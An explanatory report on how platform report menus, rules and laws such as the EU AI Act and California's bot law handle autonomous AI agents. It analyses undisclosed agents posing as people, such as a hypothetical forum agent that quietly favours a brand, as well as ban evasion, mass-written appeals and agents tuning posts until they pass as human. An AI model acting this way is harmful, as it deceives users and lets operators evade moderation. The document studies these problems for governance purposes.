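# Report and Enforcement Categories for Autonomous AI Agents on Online Platforms

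## Accounts, bots, agents and the path of an abuse report

Online platforms such as social networks, forums, marketplaces and code-hosting sites rely on users to report conduct that breaks the rules. To report a post or an account, a user picks a reason from a menu. This reason is the report category, and it determines who reviews the report and under which rule. Platforms designed these menus for people and for simple automated accounts, especially spammers. AI agents now hold accounts on the same platforms, where they answer questions, submit work and dispute moderators' decisions, often with no sign of what they are or who runs them. Existing categories may cover some of this conduct, but some may need new ones. Deciding which conduct needs a new category requires a clear idea of what an agent is and how platforms handle reports.

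### Scripts, pasted text and agents

*Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) traces the long-standing confusion over the word "bot" to differences in how accounts work (whether software or people run them), what they do on the platform, and what purpose they serve. In this report, a bot is any automated account, including one run by a simple script that follows fixed rules. An agent is an AI system that takes actions online over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step.

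The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that "agent" has no settled definition and loosely defines it as a system that uses tools to pursue a goal for a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition to decide which products to include. A system must work with little oversight, break a broad objective into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls unaided), change its surroundings through write access to a computer, and cope with vague instructions. A script that posts the same link every hour would not qualify. It works without oversight and changes things on the platform, but it has no broad objective to break into steps and cannot handle a question its author did not foresee.

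*How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, by Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues, describes two older kinds of offender. One runs a script in 2016 that makes thousands of bots post the same message, and the repetition makes them easy to spot. The other is a swindler who has spent four months winning one target's trust on a dating platform and can keep up only a limited number of such conversations. An AI agent can hold thousands of patient conversations, each of them different.

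A person who pastes chatbot text into a forum differs from an agent, even if the words are identical, because the person read the thread, asked for the text and chose to post it. The text doesn't show that choice, so a detector of AI-written prose cannot determine whether an account is an agent. Some accounts fall in between. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes "cyborgs", accounts that a person runs at some times and software runs at others. Staufer and colleagues treat autonomy as a scale that depends on the user's role, from directing the work to only watching it. Any rule has to draw a line somewhere on that scale, and some accounts will be close to it.

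An agent's account involves several parties. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, the model provider is the company that supplies its AI model, and the platform hosts the account. The Frontier Model Forum also includes the makers of the tools the agent uses. Identifying these parties matters because a report needs a respondent, the party that must answer it and can correct the conduct. For an ordinary account, the respondent is the account holder. Some platforms also allow machine accounts, which do only automated tasks and have a named or contactable human responsible for them.

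Without such an arrangement, it is hard to identify the respondent. There are few model providers, and nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A provider can cut off a customer, but the operator chose the forum and wrote the agent's instructions. Operators' control over their agents can also be limited. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that people who built or modified their own took on decisions a platform would otherwise make, and that many of their controls worked only as long as the agent followed them. One participant made file access read-only after the agent had damaged files.

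### One report, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an account on a forum for home coffee equipment answers questions about grinders at all hours, usually within two minutes. The advice is polite and mostly sound, but it favours one brand more often than chance would explain. The profile shows a first name and a photograph of a kitchen, and doesn't mention automation. A small retailer operates the AI agent that runs the account. A forum member who doesn't know this, but has begun to wonder about the account, clicks "report".

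The menu limits what the member can say. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, call flags "a thin form of communication". The form channels a complaint into the categories the platform prefers for its own review, and whatever does not fit is lost. Menus vary widely. The video app Vine once offered only a "report" button, with no reasons to choose from, while Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, counted 14 reasons on Reddit and found a form with several steps on X. Suppose the coffee forum offers four options that might apply. The table shows how a typical platform might handle the same report under each one.

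| Category the member picks | What the reviewer looks for | What the reviewer finds | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Repeated text, links, bulk posting | Varied replies, all on topic | No action, perhaps with no person involved |
| Scam or fraud | A falsehood that costs someone money | Real products at real prices | No action |
| Impersonation | A real person or brand that the account copies | Nobody | No action |
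| Fake account | Registration data, logins, linked accounts | A false name and activity at all hours | Possible suspension |

The category also affects how soon a report is reviewed. Crawford and Gillespie write that YouTube reviewers looked immediately at reports of sexual content involving minors, while other categories waited. The category can also determine whether a person sees the report at all. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), nearly every large social network now uses trained software to screen posts first, and people mostly handle edge cases and appeals. In *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (2024), GitHub staff members Tucker, Coogan and Pace report that the code-hosting site uses some automated flagging for spam but human reviewers for other violations. Reddit's moderators work from one list that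 merges user reports with hits from automatic filters and spam detection, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025). They can approve a post, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread, but none of these actions addresses who is posting, which is the problem with the coffee account.

Each category implies a rule, and the rule implies what counts as evidence. In *Being 'Targeted' about Content Moderation*, Lewington (2021) argues that categories should mirror the published rules and that the form should collect the proof. Twitter, for instance, let a reporter attach up to five further tweets, and the PlayStation 5 attaches a voice clip of up to 40 seconds. The argument is largely about reviewers' time. Lewington assumes that reviewing a whole user takes 30 minutes and reviewing a passage marked by the reporter takes one, so a thousand reports would take 500 hours or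 about 17. The figures are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that marked passages are quicker to review. The coffee report fits this approach poorly because no single reply breaks a rule. The evidence is the account's posting schedule, which shows only across hundreds of posts, and login records that only the platform holds, so the report needs the 30-minute review.

A text box would at least let the member explain. Shim and Jhaver had 2,936 people in the United States report posts through one of 54 versions of a form. Those who got a text box felt more strongly that they had a voice. The experiment measured perceptions of fairness, so it doesn't show whether the extra text helps reviewers make better decisions.

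If the reviewer concludes that something is wrong, GitHub can sanction the account in two main ways, according to Tucker and colleagues. Flagging hides everything the user has posted but lets them keep using the account, while suspension locks the user out and leaves the content visible. GitHub also says that it applies the least restrictive fix. Neither sanction suits the coffee account well. Flagging would hide many useful answers. Suspension would stop the account, but the retailer's software would still be running and could register another within minutes. Suspension would also deter the retailer less than it deters a person, because much of the deterrent is the loss of the reputation and acquaintances that come with an old account, and the retailer would lose only a login.

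The platform then notifies the member, perhaps with no more than the thank-you message that *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) shows on YouTube. The account holder should learn which rule the account broke and how, and EU law requires hosting services to explain each removal in what the European Commission calls a statement of reasons. There is decent evidence that explanations work on people. Lewington cites Riot Games, which cut later reports by as much as 13.2% by telling players why it had punished them, and a study of Reddit, which calculated that explaining every removal would lower the odds of future removals by 20.8%. Those gains depend on readers understanding the notice and changing their behavior. A notice to the coffee account helps only if the retailer reads it or it gets into the agent's instructions.

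Appeals rest on a similar assumption, because the person responsible for the account is normally the one who asks the platform to reconsider. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), treats an appeal as a sign of sincerity, since deliberate bad actors are unlikely to waste time on one, and adds that a longer form filters out weak appeals. Both points depend on appeals taking effort to write. An agent can write a courteous, well-argued appeal in seconds and another the next day, so appeals become a poorer guide to who has a grievance.

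The company finally counts the case in its transparency report, which gives figures on its enforcement. Platforms in the EU also send their decisions to a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets the database's format and requires one of 16 categories for each decision. An optional keyword covers "inauthentic accounts", which the trading platform eToro (2025) lists under "Scams and/or fraud". The schema has no keyword for bots, agents or ban evasion, and the type of account can only be business or private. Platforms must state whether their own decision was automated, but there is no field for whether the account was automated, so a researcher could not use this database to count cases like the coffee account.

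### What older categories assume about the offender

Platforms had ways of sorting abuse before agents arrived, and the most influential was first developed for disinformation. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) says the problem with a deceptive campaign may lie in the actor, such as an intelligence service behind a false persona; the behaviour, meaning techniques that make a few actors look like many; or the content, the only part that every user can see and judge. According to Brookings, the scheme has informed the way many of the biggest technology companies tackle disinformation. Brookings also published a proposal to add distribution as a category, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect.

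Content rules are the easiest to apply to agents, because they prohibit a threat regardless of who or what wrote it. Actor rules are the hardest, because they depend on intent. François's manipulative actors engage "knowingly and with clear intent", but a reviewer looking for intent behind the coffee account has to look to the retailer, who may have asked only for helpful answers and more sales. Behaviour rules fall in between. Reviewers can apply them to a pattern of activity without establishing a motive, but François had in mind a small group of people making itself look larger.

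The narrower categories also carry assumptions. The spam category, the first kind of abuse that users could report, presumes a sender who wants volume. The textbook chapter *Spam and Online Fraud* says spam exists to deliver a payload, either an advertisement or malware. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means networks of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) stressed that the company acted on behaviour, regardless of who was behind it or what they posted. But Meta's current rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, describes a network "controlled by the same individual or individuals" with the goal of deceiving people or evading enforcement. Agents with different operators might start acting together without such a controller. The problem is not entirely new. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*,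 Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019) found it hard to tell an orchestrated campaign from the spontaneous behaviour of a crowd.

The safety vendor ActiveFence's glossary defines ban evasion as getting around a ban, often by creating at least one more account. "Evasion" implies that the same person has come back and knows about the ban. For an agent, "the same" could mean the same operator, model, instructions or stored memory, which Stanford HAI (2026) notes can now persist across sessions and platforms. If the coffee retailer deletes the suspended agent and starts a new one on another model, the same operator has returned, but arguably with a different agent.

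### Four kinds of conduct and a test

Four kinds of conduct are candidates for new treatment. Undisclosed autonomy is when an agent acts among people who believe it is a person or a tool that a person supervises. The coffee account is an example. Retaliation is hostile action against someone for rejecting, reporting or banning the agent, and does not include ordinary appeals. Ban evasion is returning to a platform under another account after being removed. Coordinated agent activity is several agents acting together, whether an operator arranged it or it arose among the agents.

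The test for each is this reference's own, and it consists of four questions:

1. Do existing rules miss the conduct?
2. Does a reviewer need different evidence?
3. Must someone other than the account answer for it?
4. Does the usual sanction fail?

There are three possible decisions about the report menu. A separate category makes sense if the rules don't cover the conduct and at least one other answer is also yes. If the rules already cover the conduct but the evidence, the respondent or the sanction differs, an "agent suspected" marker on an existing category should be enough. The reporter would still choose "harassment", for example, and the marker would send the case to a reviewer who knows to look for an operator. The menu stays as it is if every answer is no, or if the only gap is in the wording of a rule, which the platform can fix without adding an option. An old-fashioned script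 that posts one link a thousand times requires no change to the menu because spam rules cover it, the repetition is enough evidence, the account holder owns the script, and removing the posts defeats its purpose.

A separate category needs a strong justification because new categories have drawbacks. Lewington warns that too many options leave reporters unable to choose. Shim and Jhaver note that some people use reports to pursue a vendetta or to gang up on a poster. An "AI agent" option would give them an accusation that is easy to make and hard to disprove, particularly against someone who writes stiffly or in a second language. Reports also achieve little unless the process for handling them works. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites an audit in which Li and colleagues found user reports on X inadequate for dealing with non-consensual deepfakes.

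## What platform rules and report forms say about agents

Whether existing rules miss the conduct, the first question in the test, depends on what platforms have written down. The rules that come closest to covering agents are mostly about automated accounts in general, text from a language model, or profiles of people who don't exist. An agent can fall under all of these rules or none of them.

The table compares four platforms. The GitHub column is based on the Terms of Service effective 27 April 2026, and the Wikipedia column is based on English Wikipedia's bot policy. The LinkedIn column draws on the user agreement effective 20 November 2024 (LinkedIn, 2024), an undated version of LinkedIn's list of prohibited conduct, and a report option from July 2026. The Instagram column covers only a labelling rule from August 2026.

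| | GitHub | English Wikipedia | LinkedIn | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May an agent hold an account? | Yes, if a human sets it up | Yes, with approval for each task | No, the rules prohibit access by bots | The labelling rule doesn't cover who runs an account |
| Must it declare itself? | The account terms don't require it | Yes, in its name and on its user page | Not applicable | Only if the profile shows an AI-generated person |
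| Nearest report option | Abuse report to GitHub or to a project's maintainers | Message to the operator, or a public noticeboard | "Seems like AI slop", on posts | Instagram's own systems look for unlabelled profiles |
| Who is responsible? | The human owner | The operator | The member | The profile's owner |
| Sanction | Removal of content or closure of the account | Block, with possible sanctions for the operator | For a slop report: the post disappears from the reporter's feed and the poster gets an alert | Loss of recommendations |

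Each platform can hold someone responsible, at least under its written rules. But no report option in the table is specifically for automation, so a user who suspects an agent has to say so in a text box or choose a reason meant for something else.

Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, reports that Reddit has no platform-wide AI policy and that the moderators of each forum set their own rules. A complaint about an AI-written post could therefore succeed in one forum and fail in another. Gupta is writing about AI-made content, though, so this doesn't show how Reddit's site-wide rules treat automated accounts.

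Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, so the presumption there is that an account is automated, not that a person runs it, as on most platforms. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article in a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes the site as populated exclusively by agents, while Gizmodo notes that people direct most of the content to some degree. If Gizmodo is right, readers can't see the human involvement, and a report option for undisclosed automation would make little sense.

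### GitHub's machine accounts

GitHub has the most explicit rule on who is responsible for an automated account, although the rule is not specific to AI. Only humans may register accounts. GitHub permits machine accounts if an individual human sets the account up, accepts the terms on its behalf, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. The account may perform only automated tasks. Several people may direct it, but the owner is ultimately responsible. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to one free personal account.

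Suppose a developer runs an agent that finds small bugs in open-source projects on GitHub and submits fixes as pull requests, which each project's maintainers accept or reject. GitHub's account terms allow this if the developer registers the machine account and then hands it to the agent, but not if the agent fills in the sign-up form itself, however good its fixes are. The person who registered the account is responsible for everything the agent does with it, even if several people give the agent instructions.

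Holding the owner responsible deals with a problem that actor rules usually have, because a reviewer doesn't need to know what the developer intended or whether the developer or the agent chose a particular project. The rule also works when an agent's behaviour surprised its owner.

The account terms require less disclosure. GitHub needs a working email address, but a real name is optional for most free accounts, and the terms don't require the owner to mark a machine account as automated or link it to a personal one. GitHub can contact the owner, but a maintainer who receives the account's pull request may not know that there is an owner. A machine account with a human-sounding name can comply with the terms and still be a case of undisclosed autonomy.

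GitHub's terms reserve machine accounts for automated tasks, but the account section has no matching clause that reserves personal accounts for manual work. A developer might let an agent use a personal account overnight and take over in the morning, an arrangement similar to the "cyborg" accounts that bot researchers describe. GitHub allows only one person to use each login. It is unclear whether an agent with the password counts as a second user, since the clause was plainly about people. The account holder is still responsible for all activity under the account.

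GitHub's limit on free accounts could also help with ban evasion. The limit applies per person, so an operator who has one free machine account and opens a second breaks the terms even if the two agents have different models, instructions and memory. GitHub doesn't have to decide whether "the same" agent has returned, but it does have to connect both accounts to one person, which is hard when a new email address is free. The limit also covers only free accounts, so an operator willing to pay can run more.

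The reporting system only partly matches these rules. GitHub's *Reporting abuse or spam* gives separate instructions for reporting a user, an organisation, a repository, an issue or pull request, a discussion, a comment, an app and a contact link. It gives none for a machine account, so a reporter would treat it as a user by opening the profile, clicking "Block or Report" and then "Report abuse", and describing the behaviour in a contact form that goes to GitHub Support. If the project has switched the feature on, the reporter can also report a pull request or comment to the project's maintainers, choosing a reason from a menu.

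Whether a report goes to the maintainers or to GitHub matters more for agents than for most other complaints. Maintainers can judge whether a fix is bad or a comment is rude, but only GitHub can check who registered the account. GitHub also lets only owners, collaborators, earlier contributors and people with write access report individual contributions. Someone who notices an agent submitting the same faulty fix to ten projects they have never contributed to would have to report the agent's profile instead. That is probably the better route, because the pattern is visible only across projects.

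GitHub's rules already establish who answers for an agent, so the gap is mostly in how reports are routed and whether they show that an agent may be involved. An "agent suspected" marker could send these reports to staff who can look up the owner, without creating a new offence.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia's bot policy goes further and requires operators to get approval for each task before their bots edit pages, upload files or create accounts. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with technical experience, decides which tasks may go ahead.

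The prospective operator files a public request that describes precisely what the bot will do and links to any discussion showing that other editors want it done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work. Other editors can then ask questions or object. A member of the group will usually approve a short trial, during which the operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and fixes its mistakes. If the trial goes well and the task has support, the group approves it, and an editor who can assign user rights adds a "bot" flag to the account. By default, the flag hides the bot's edits in the public list of recent changes, so an approved bot gets less routine scrutiny than a newcomer. A completely new task usually needs another request. The policy quotes an editor who compares running a bot without approval to driving without a licence, which can get you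 into trouble even if you drive well.

The bot also needs its own account. Its name should make clear that it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot", and its user page must prominently identify the operator's account. The policy treats both accounts as belonging to the same person. Any administrator may immediately block an account that performs automated tasks without approval, and sanctions can extend to the operator.

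Under the policy, unsupervised bots should generally not make changes that depend on context, including spelling and grammar corrections, because nobody can foresee every case in which such a change would be wrong. The policy allows exceptions, for instance where the community has accepted a known error rate for a bot that reverts vandalism. An AI agent could plausibly win approval for one narrow job of this kind, but an agent that reads articles and rewrites whatever seems weak would have almost no chance, since all its edits depend on context.

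Under the policy, operators also should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. They have to answer questions themselves, promptly and civilly, or make sure that other people do. An agent that disputes a moderator's decision from its own account therefore violates the policy, even if every message is polite. On the coffee forum, this rule would require the retailer to write the appeal, which would restore some of the effort that makes an appeal informative. However, the forum could apply the rule only if it knew that the account was automated, and an operator could still paste in a letter that the agent had drafted.

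### The rule against AI-written articles

In addition to its bot policy, Wikipedia adopted a guideline on text on 24 November 2025. It stated only that editors should not use large language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and did not cover existing articles. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

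In March 2026 they replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Quartz, citing 404 Media and The Verge, dates the decision to 20 March and gives the vote as 40 to 2. A count of 44 to 2 also circulates, and Adair's figure of more than 40 participants fits either.

Editors may still use a model in two ways. They may ask it to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use it to help translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) reports one editor's view that the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry".

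Both exceptions depend on a human. An agent working alone has no writing "of its own" that a person has reviewed, so its articles fall under the ban. The guideline covers both a student who pastes chatbot text and an agent that writes all night, so editors can apply it without working out whether an account is a person or an agent. This is an advantage over the bot policy, which requires proof of automation. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, had both cases in mind and told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person using the same model.

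The guideline bans AI-written text only in articles, so it doesn't cover an agent's other actions, such as filing complaints, joining deletion discussions, or changing categories. The bot policy covers these because it applies to every logged action, but editors can enforce it only after they have found out that software is running the account.

### Agents that edit at human pace

Speed is a central reason for the bot policy. Bots can edit far faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can do severe damage before anyone intervenes. By convention, a bot makes at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for more. High-speed, semi-automated editing by a person may also count as bot activity.

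In early 2026 editors discussed whether this was enough for AI agents. The Wikipedian covered the thread, which drew more than 140 comments. Some participants argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already applied to agents, whatever technology they used. Others replied that an agent can cause concern without editing quickly or in bulk.

Both have a point, because the policy uses two different tests. The approval requirement covers automated editing at any speed, so an unapproved agent that makes one edit a day breaks it. But editors can see only the time, size and wording of each change in an edit history, not whether a person decided to make it. The provision on bot-like editing relies on these visible signs and looks for speed, so it misses an unapproved agent that edits at human pace.

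Twenty edits a minute is 1,200 an hour, which is 200 times the rate of an agent that makes six edits an hour. A keen volunteer could match the slower rate for an evening. If the agent never stops, it makes 144 edits a day and 4,320 in 30 days. Its activity looks unusual only because it continues through nights and weekends, so hours of activity over a week would be a better signal than edits per minute. An operator could hide even that by having the agent pause for eight hours a day, which would reduce its output by a third.

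TomWikiAssist, an agent that editors blocked in March 2026, worked at a roughly human pace and volume. Volunteers who check new articles noticed it because its writing looked AI-generated. They had whole articles to judge, whereas an agent that only corrected dates or replaced dead links would leave very little prose to recognise. The coffee account could similarly become harder to detect, because its most suspicious feature, two-minute replies at all hours, is also the easiest for the retailer to change.

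The weakness is mainly in the evidence. Wikipedia already requires approval for slow agents, so a new rule saying so would help little. It needs ways to notice these agents and a reason for their operators to come forward.

### Slop and invented people

LinkedIn and Instagram both changed their treatment of AI in the summer of 2026, and both changes can look like rules about agents.

On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on posts. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a way to flag posts that seem low-quality or too reliant on AI. LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, acknowledged that slop is hard to define and said the reports would help tune the company's models. SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026) says the option would later be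 available on comments. A report hides the post from the reporter's feed and privately alerts its author, according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' report button for AI-generated posts*.

This option is closer to a preference setting than to an abuse report. The reporter gives an opinion about quality, and LinkedIn uses it to adjust feeds. The option doesn't separate agents from people, and it isn't meant to. Srinivasan said that using AI isn't always bad and that many people refine their thoughts with it. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, flagged 40% of long posts on LinkedIn and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. If those figures are roughly right, many of the posts reported as slop will come from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer, so the reports will be of little help in identifying accounts that run by themselves.

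The private alert makes sense for such people, who may not realise how their posts sound. It is less useful when the poster is an agent. The alert changes nothing if the operator never reads it. If the agent reads it, the operator can use the alerts to test which phrasing passes for human, and have the agent rewrite its posts until the alerts stop.

TechSpot reports that people have used the option more than a million times since the launch. LinkedIn says that views of content it classifies as slop fell by 40% in recent weeks. It attributes the fall to both the reports and changes in its detection systems, so the contribution of the reports is unknown. The measure also depends on LinkedIn's own classification, and LinkedIn hasn't said whether the total amount of AI-generated content is falling.

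LinkedIn does act against automation, but separately. Srinivasan said that its systems block hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments a day and had stopped "billions of other automation attempts" in about two months, including posting at scale. This enforcement targets conduct and in principle covers agents. But it seems to rely a good deal on volume, so LinkedIn would have the same difficulty as Wikipedia with an agent that works at human pace. A member who suspects an agent could use the slop option, but LinkedIn would learn only that the member disliked the post.

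At the end of August 2026, Instagram announced that it was renaming its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile". *Instagram will limit reach for unlabeled AI-generated profiles* (KNTS) explains that the label is for accounts built around an AI-generated person. It had been optional, with no effect on distribution. Now a profile that features such a person without the label may lose its place in recommendations, which are how most accounts reach people who don't already follow them. Creators who use AI for captions, graphics or photo editing don't need the label. Bell (2026), in *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account*, notes that Instagram isn't cracking down on other kinds of AI slop. Its parent company, Meta, has a separate rule for individual posts, under which it may require a label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio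 that someone made or altered digitally.

An account can use an invented face without being autonomous, or the reverse. A student who generates pictures of an imaginary model and posts them by hand needs the label, but an agent that answers every comment under a shop's logo doesn't. The coffee account, whose profile shows a kitchen, wouldn't need it either. If the retailer gave it an AI-generated barista as a profile picture, the label might apply, but customers would learn from it only that the barista was AI-generated, not who or what was answering their questions.

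Even so, a platform could adapt Instagram's procedure for unlabelled AI influencers to undisclosed autonomy. Instagram notifies the owners of unlabelled profiles it detects, who can check the account's status, add the label to restore eligibility, or appeal. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* reports that the company admits its detection may be wrong and restores profiles that win an appeal. Because adding the label ends the penalty, an operator has a reason to comply instead of starting again under another name. The platform would first have to detect autonomy, though, and an agent's posts lack the kind of evidence that a generated face leaves in an image.

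YouTube has used a harsher sanction. Gupta reports that it terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under a policy on "inauthentic content", which targets mass-produced, templated videos with no human creative input. Because the policy considers human input, it comes closer to addressing autonomy than the LinkedIn and Instagram measures do. But it still depends on the videos' content, so it could cover a person who mass-produces templated videos with AI tools and miss an agent that makes each video different.

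### What forty platforms publish

These examples are few and recent. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* gives a broader but earlier view, based on data collected between April and June 2025.

The study covered 40 popular social media platforms, 20 from an earlier study of moderation rules and 20 from a ranking of the thousand most popular websites. They included Facebook, X, Stack Overflow, DeviantArt and Pornhub. For each platform, the researchers collected an average of 7.6 starting links to its terms, guidelines, help pages and official announcements, partly through keyword searches. A program then followed these links, saved the 2,518 pages that mentioned AI, and extracted each sentence with a keyword plus the five sentences before and after it. Two researchers independently checked whether the material concerned AI-generated content on the platform. They kept 431 passages from 361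 pages, about one in seven of those saved.

Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content. The rest relied on their general content rules. The researchers sorted the measures into six types:

- applying existing content rules to AI-generated material
- disclosing or labelling it
- restricting it through rules specific to AI
- limiting how users earn money from it
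- putting safeguards on the platform's own AI tools
- helping users to understand it or control how much they see

Most platforms focused on the first two. Platforms built around creative work or shared knowledge were more likely to address ownership and payment. The researchers recommend more explicit and comprehensive policies and better tools for users.

All six types concern content or the tools that make it. None covers who runs an account, whether it acts without approval, or who answers for it. The study can't show whether platforms had such rules in 2025, because the researchers searched for terms related to AI and kept only passages about AI-generated content. GitHub's clause on machine accounts doesn't mention AI, so the same search would miss a similar clause on any of the 40 platforms. The study is good evidence that policies written for generative AI centred on content. To find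 rules on automated accounts, one has to read the older account terms, which on GitHub and Wikipedia are more useful for agents than the newer AI rules.

A study of published policies also can't show whether platforms enforce them. A platform may have a strict rule but too few reviewers, or no rule about agents but an effective spam team. LinkedIn, for example, prohibits bots, yet operators still made billions of attempts in two months. That count includes only blocked attempts, so it can't show what share LinkedIn catches.

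Enforcement of the same rule can also vary from one account to the next. The researchers cite work by Mink and colleagues, who found that the demographic identity presented in deepfake LinkedIn profiles significantly biased human reviewers' moderation decisions. An agent's operator can choose that identity freely and change it after a ban.

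## What the law asks of platforms and of agent operators

Where platform rules don't cover agents, the law may require agents to identify themselves or platforms to act on reports. By December 2026 the EU had both kinds of rules, but there was little connection between them. California requires disclosure only when a bot deceives people to make a sale or win votes. The UK's Online Safety Act covers the content agents post but has no general disclosure rule for agents.

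### The EU's duty to disclose an AI

Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this duty but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

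The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other parts of the Act, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general start date stayed the same. The regulation changed one transparency duty, Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, a deadline that has also passed. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

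Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider is often not the model provider, because Article 50 doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models. If the coffee retailer buys a finished forum agent from a software company, the software company has to build in the disclosure. The retailer is only a "deployer", and Article 50(1) puts no duty on deployers. If the retailer develops the agent in-house, it is the provider. A moderator can't tell from the account whether the retailer or a software company has broken the rule.

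Hobbyists are a harder case. The law covers open-source systems, though not suppliers of mere components, and its exemption for purely personal use applies only to deployers, not providers. On a literal reading, someone who builds an agent at home and releases it on a forum could be a provider with a duty to disclose, though regulators seem unlikely to prioritize such cases.

The guidelines specifically mention coding agents and bots on social networks. Under them, an agent should disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people should instruct it to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Naming the person behind the agent would tell a platform who should answer a complaint, but this part of the guidance has weaker legal support because Article 50(1) itself requires only that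 people know they are dealing with an AI.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the agent must also answer truthfully when someone asks what it is. A line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The coffee account, with its first name and its kitchen, does not meet the disclosure requirement under any interpretation.

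The duty applies even without a sale or any intent to deceive. An agent that discusses hiking trails on a forum and sells nothing is covered because people can reply to it and it can respond. The duty does not apply if a person properly reviews each reply and sends it as their own, but it still applies if a person merely could step in.

An agent that submits bug fixes to open-source projects is also covered if it can discuss them with maintainers. Its provider might invoke the exception for obvious AI. The European Commission limits this exception to situations with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and gives code-review chatbots available only to professional developers as an example. The exception probably doesn't apply to the bug-fixing agent, because a maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger hasn't chosen to open a tool they know is software,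 as those developers have. An account name ending in "Bot", as on Wikipedia, would help but might not be enough, since a simple script could have the same kind of name.

Platforms have no duty under Article 50 when they only host what someone else's agent posts. The guidelines "strongly" encourage them to preserve labels and help people detect AI content, but market surveillance authorities handle enforcement. Platforms can't assume that every undeclared agent is unlawful, because the Act exempts some systems that law enforcement uses to investigate crimes.

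### California's narrower bot law

California has had a disclosure law since July 2019, but it covers far less. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies when someone uses a bot to communicate with a person in California and intends to mislead them about its artificial identity. The bot's user must also aim to knowingly deceive that person about the message's content in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

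This law does not cover the hiking agent or the bug-fixing agent, even if they claim to be human, because neither is selling anything or seeking votes. It might not cover the coffee account either. The retailer wants sales and hides the automation, but could argue that its advice about grinders is honest and so doesn't deceive anyone about the content. A prosecutor would have to prove that deception from advice that is mostly sound.

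Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue under it, although they may try California's unfair competition law instead. The law also exempts the service providers of online platforms, so it does not require a platform to act on a report about an undeclared bot.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have broadened the law, but it failed to pass. The California Legislature's records show that a committee held it on 29 August 2025. According to BillTrack50, the bill would have required bots to disclose what they are at first contact and to answer questions about their identity truthfully. The hiking agent's silence could have mattered under those requirements.

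### What EU platforms must do with a report

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, governs how platforms handle reports. Article 16 requires every hosting service to let anyone report specific content they consider illegal. The report should explain why the content is illegal, say exactly where it is, normally include the reporter's name and email address, and confirm that the reporter is acting in good faith. The platform must acknowledge the report, decide diligently and tell the reporter the outcome.

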